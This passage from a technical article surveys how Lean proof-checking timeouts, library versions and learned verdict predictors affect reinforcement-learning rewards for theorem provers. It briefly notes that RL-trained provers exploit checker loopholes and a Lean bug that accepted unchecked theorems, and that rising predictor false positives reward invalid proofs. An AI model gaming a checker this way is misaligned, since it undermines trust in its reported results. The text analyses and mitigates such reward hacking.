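Running fewer proofs at once leaves more memory and processor time for each. Milikic and colleagues' throughput rose by only 15% from 32 workers to 64 and by under 1% from 64 to 96, so going back to 32 would reduce it by about 13%. Checking a batch would take about 483 seconds instead of 420, making the whole training step 6% longer.

How many timeouts using fewer workers would prevent depends on why going from 32 to 64 workers sped up checking so little. If all the workers were busy throughout, each check must have taken about 1.7 times as long with 64 workers as with 32, and crowding would have caused many of the timeouts. If a few slow checks held up the batch instead, as the group believes, using fewer workers would prevent few timeouts. The paper doesn't give the checking times of the same proofs with 32 and 64 workers, which would show which explanation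 is right.

Limiting the memory each process can use makes it less likely that one proof will crash others running beside it. The appendix to *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes LooKeng, a Python interface to Lean that tracks memory use and stops a process when it exceeds a set threshold. A proof stopped this way still gets no verdict.

A generous time limit takes less compute when checking is faster. Kimina Lean Server saves time by reusing environments, so Mathlib stays loaded between proofs. Xin and colleagues explain that the server stores environments by header, the opening lines of a file that contain its imports, and discards the least recently used when it runs out of room. In a hypothetical case where loading takes 10 seconds and checking takes 5, reuse cuts the time per proof from 15 seconds to 5.

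The server also runs many workers in parallel. This shortens the wait for a batch but doesn't make any single proof faster to check, so a proof that needs 70 seconds still fails under a 60-second limit.

Milikic and colleagues compared the Kimina server with their own pipeline on 10,000 proofs, using 64 workers for each. Kimina averaged 0.164 seconds per proof. Their pipeline averaged 0.179, but it also compared each theorem with the original statement. Both systems already reuse environments, so a lab with either one can't expect another large gain from reuse. It could buy more processors. The group notes that another prover, Kimina-Prover Preview, used 640 processor cores for checking during training.

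### Leaving timeouts out of the group

The trainer can also treat a timeout as an unknown result and exclude that rollout from the group. In the earlier example, where one of eight correct proofs timed out, the other seven would all have a reward of 1, so every advantage would correctly be 0.

This takes no computing time, but it doesn't restore the lost reward. If the only correct proof of a hard theorem times out, the seven remaining rewards are all 0 and the model still learns nothing from the group.

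It also means that training no longer discourages slow proofs. Suppose a model writes four proofs with explicit steps, two correct and two wrong, and four with a slow `nlinarith` call, of which one passes and three time out.

| Proofs | Advantage if timeouts score 0 | Advantage if timeouts are left out |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit steps, correct (2) | +1.29 each | +0.82 each |
| Explicit steps, wrong (2) | −0.77 each | −1.22 each |
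| `nlinarith`, passed (1) | +1.29 | +0.82 |
| `nlinarith`, timed out (3) | −0.77 each | None |
| Total for explicit steps | +1.03 | −0.82 |
| Total for `nlinarith` | −1.03 | +0.82 |

Scoring timeouts as 0 pushes the model towards explicit steps, while leaving them out pushes it towards `nlinarith`, although three of the four `nlinarith` proofs never finished. In terms of correctness, favouring `nlinarith` is right if those three proofs were correct and wrong if they were hopeless searches. Either way, leaving timeouts out would lead the model to write more slow proofs, and a growing share of its rollouts would end without a verdict.

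One compromise is to exclude timeouts from the average and then give each one a small fixed penalty. In this example, an advantage of −0.27 per timeout would cancel the push towards `nlinarith`. Neither Milikic and colleagues nor Kim and Yun tested this or any other way of excluding timeouts.

Not dividing by the group's standard deviation also limits the damage. Gu and colleagues trained their model this way, subtracting only the group's average. If one of eight correct proofs timed out, it would get an advantage of −0.875 instead of −2.65, and the other seven would each get +0.125 instead of +0.38.

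### One library version or several

Pinning means fixing the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib. For example, LeanInteract's *custom lean configuration* shows a project file that pins Mathlib to the tag v4.18.0. Pinning takes almost no effort at first and prevents a library update from changing verdicts halfway through training. It doesn't help a model that learned its lemma names from another version.

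The drawback of training on a fixed version grows as the library changes. Milikic and colleagues published results for Lean 4.15.0 in October 2026. That same month, *The irrationality exponent of the lemniscate period* (2026), a mathematics paper with a Lean proof, used version 4.34.1. A prover trained on the older version would need updating, or its proofs would need repairs, before it could contribute reliably to such a project.

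A harness can check proofs under several Lean versions instead of just one. The Python package LeanInteract makes this easier. Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak (2025) introduced it in *RLMEval* with a benchmark drawn from six research projects, whose Lean versions range from 4.7.0-rc2 to 4.14.0-rc3. To support such a range, they adapted the latest Lean REPL features by hand to 41 versions. The package's release page lists support for versions from 4.8.0-rc1 to 4.26.0-rc2.

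Someone has to keep this support up to date. According to its changelog, lean_interact had one release on 30 June 2025 to add Lean 4.21.0 and another the next day to add two pre-releases of 4.22.0. Each version also needs its own copy of Mathlib on disk and, while in use, its own loaded environment in memory.

A harness can recover proofs that fail only because of a library change by accepting any proof that passes under at least one of its Lean versions. In the comparison of 23,092 attempts described earlier, a harness using Lean 4.15.0 could have recovered 247 proofs by rechecking its roughly 15,500 rejections under 4.9.0-rc1. That is about 63 rechecks for each proof recovered.

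Accepting a proof that passes under any one version can also let false proofs through, because the harness then inherits every version's bugs. Both versions in that comparison have the bug that let a tactic report success without a properly checked theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find any loophole that raises their reward, and recommend using patched versions of Lean.

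The opposite rule is to reward only proofs that pass under every version. This would deny rewards to correct proofs more often, but it would push the model towards proofs that survive library changes. Lu and colleagues apply a similar rule to their advice on shortening proofs. They list a technique as compatible with a version only if every shortened proof that used it still compiles under that version.

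The harness can also include the error message in a new prompt to the model. In Numina's *Kimina-Prover-RL* (2025), half of the 256 prompts in each training step contain an earlier failed proof and Lean's feedback, for the model to correct. The model can then try another lemma name after an "unknown identifier" error, or split the proof into smaller parts after a heartbeat timeout. The original proof still gets no reward, and repairs take up half of each batch. Numina doesn't report how many of the repaired proofs were originally correct.

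### What to record

Recording the conditions of a check lets other people judge how many correct proofs a result may have missed, though it doesn't recover those proofs. It takes little more than a few lines in a paper. The paper on the lemniscate period gives the exact Lean version and the commit identifiers for Lean and Mathlib. It also supplies a script that limits compilation to two processes at once, with up to four threads each.

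A training report would also need the heartbeat and time limits, whether each applies to a command or a whole proof, the number of workers and the type of machine. Timeouts should appear separately from heartbeat errors and crashes, and as counts, because readers may not know what a percentage measures. In the audit, for example, 870 timeouts are 3.54% of all rollouts but 3.57% of those that contained code, and the share without an original verdict is 4.42%.

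Ammanamanchi and colleagues ask benchmark maintainers to state which Lean and Mathlib versions a data set targets. They also recommend that harnesses record the exact proof counted as a success, so that others can recheck it under different limits.

### Predicting the verdicts that arrive late

Milikic and colleagues trained language models to predict Lean's verdicts. In their hybrid reward system, 64 Lean workers begin checking a batch of 1,024 proofs while eight GPUs predict the verdict on each one. Predicting the whole batch takes about 90 seconds on average. The harness keeps the verdicts Lean has returned by then, about 43% of the total, uses predictions for the rest and cancels the unfinished checks. Proofs without code or with forbidden words can't earn a reward from a prediction.

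The predictor, which the paper calls a cascade, consists of two models. The first estimates the chance that the proof is valid. If the estimate is below 50%, the cascade rejects the proof. Otherwise, the second model copies the proof and adds the goals and error messages it predicts Lean would produce. The cascade accepts the proof only if the second model reaches the end of the copy without predicting an error.

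Hybrid rewards cut the time per training step by 31%, from about 1,050 seconds to 720. The table compares the resulting provers on miniF2F after one pass through the training problems.

| Source of rewards | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean only, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Lean and cascade | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| Lean and cascade, second run | 62.7% | 72.1% |
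| Cascade only | 59.0% | 70.7% |
| Lean and first model only | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Lean and ModernBERT, a small classifier | 48.4% | 63.1% |

At pass@1, the hybrid system matched Lean with a 60-second limit. It also beat Lean with a 13-second limit, which took the same time per step. Its 1.1-point advantage over the 60-second run at pass@32 is less certain, because it is about twice its standard error and the group did only one 60-second run.

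The cascade accepted 371 (80.1%) of the 463 valid proofs that the audit recovered, but it also makes mistakes on proofs that Lean would have judged correctly within 60 seconds. When the group replayed the audit's rollouts with a 90-second cutoff, the hybrid verdicts agreed with Lean's in 92.5% of the 23,489 cases that had an original verdict. The remaining cases are about 1,760 errors, nearly five times the 371 valid proofs that the cascade accepted.

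The cascade rejected 14.9% of the valid proofs in those data and accepted 11.6% of the invalid ones. If it was as accurate on unfinished checks as on finished ones, roughly 1,200 of the 1,760 errors were correct proofs that received no reward. That is about 8% of all correct proofs, compared with 3% under the plain 60-second limit. The hybrid system therefore probably caused more false negatives than it removed, yet the prover did just as well. Perhaps the cascade's errors do less harm because they depend less on checking time, or perhaps error rates this size matter little. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

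Rewarding invalid proofs is a more serious problem, because the model can learn to produce more of them. The group continued the hybrid runs to step 250 and measured the false-positive rate, the share of invalid proofs that the predictor accepted.

| Predictor | Step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% |
| First model only | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% |
| ModernBERT | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

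Lean's verdicts correct some of these errors. At step 250, the cascade supplied the reward for about 56% of rollouts, so if its errors were unrelated to checking time, roughly 16% of wrong proofs would have earned a reward. ModernBERT accepted almost everything, and after one pass through the data, the model trained with it had a lower pass@1 than before GRPO. The group suggests updating the predictor with new Lean verdicts between training cycles but did not try it.

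The predictors also take a lot of computing power to train. The cascade's two models needed 728 GPU-hours, while a hybrid run saves about 130 compared with a 60-second run. It would therefore take six hybrid runs to save more GPU-hours than the training used, not counting the labelling of 4.84 million programs. The group expects less benefit for labs with many more processors, where Lean's checks may not delay training.

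A more cautious system could wait for Lean and use predictions only for proofs that time out. With the cascade's 80.1% acceptance rate, the system would recover about 15 correct proofs per step. If the cascade also accepted 11.6% of the invalid proofs that timed out, the system would reward one or two wrong proofs per step. This approach would save no time, though, and Milikic and colleagues did not test it.

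Predictions can also set the order in which Lean checks proofs, so that no wrong proof passes on a prediction alone. Milikic and colleagues tested this on groups of attempts at the same ProofNet problem, each group with at least one valid proof. With one Lean check per group, choosing the attempt by prediction found a valid proof in 57.2% of groups, compared with 47.9% for a random choice. This is useful in a search for one good proof, but a training step needs a reward for every attempt.

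### Making proofs less brittle

The remaining approach is to change the proofs. A model can replace a broad tactic with explicit steps, so that Lean has less to search for. To find these steps, it can write `simp?` instead of `simp`, which makes Lean suggest a `simp only` call that lists the lemmas it used. But this call names more lemmas, any of which the library might later rename. Explicit proofs also use more tokens, which matters if the model has a tight limit on output length.

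Gu and colleagues trained ProofOptimizer, a 7-billion-parameter model, to shorten proofs that Lean has already accepted. A separate program first removes tactics that do nothing. The model then writes many shorter versions, Lean checks them, and the shortest valid one becomes the starting point for the next round. After eight rounds, the average proof was 87% shorter on miniF2F and 57% shorter on PutnamBench.

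Most of the shortened proofs were also faster to check. Of the 194 miniF2F proofs, 114 had a speedup of more than 10%, as did 50 of the 75 PutnamBench proofs. But some became much slower because the model had replaced several efficient steps with a short brute-force search. Lu and colleagues found that checking time for the shortened miniF2F proofs rose by an average of 13% per proof, even though the total fell, because a few large slowdowns outweighed many small improvements.

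Choosing the version with the fewest heartbeats instead of the fewest tokens avoids this. Gu and colleagues then got speedups of more than 10% on 138 miniF2F proofs instead of 114, and the proofs were only slightly longer. The difference was larger in Lu and colleagues' system, where the average checking time for miniF2F proofs about doubled when the system searched only for short proofs, but fell by 30% when it favoured techniques known to save checking time.

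The earlier version tests showed that shortening proofs does not reliably protect them against library changes, but it may produce better training data. Gu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same problems, one with the original proofs and one with shortened versions, which averaged 85 tokens instead of 147. The copy trained on shortened proofs scored about 2% higher on miniF2F. This was supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate given proofs, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

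Simplification takes far too many checks to apply to every rollout. The full eight rounds use 2,432 attempts per theorem, more than twice as many as Milikic and colleagues' prover generates in a whole training step. It also can't restore a reward that the harness has withheld, because it starts from proofs that Lean has accepted. It is better suited to the time between training runs, when a lab could simplify a selection of accepted proofs and train the next model on them.
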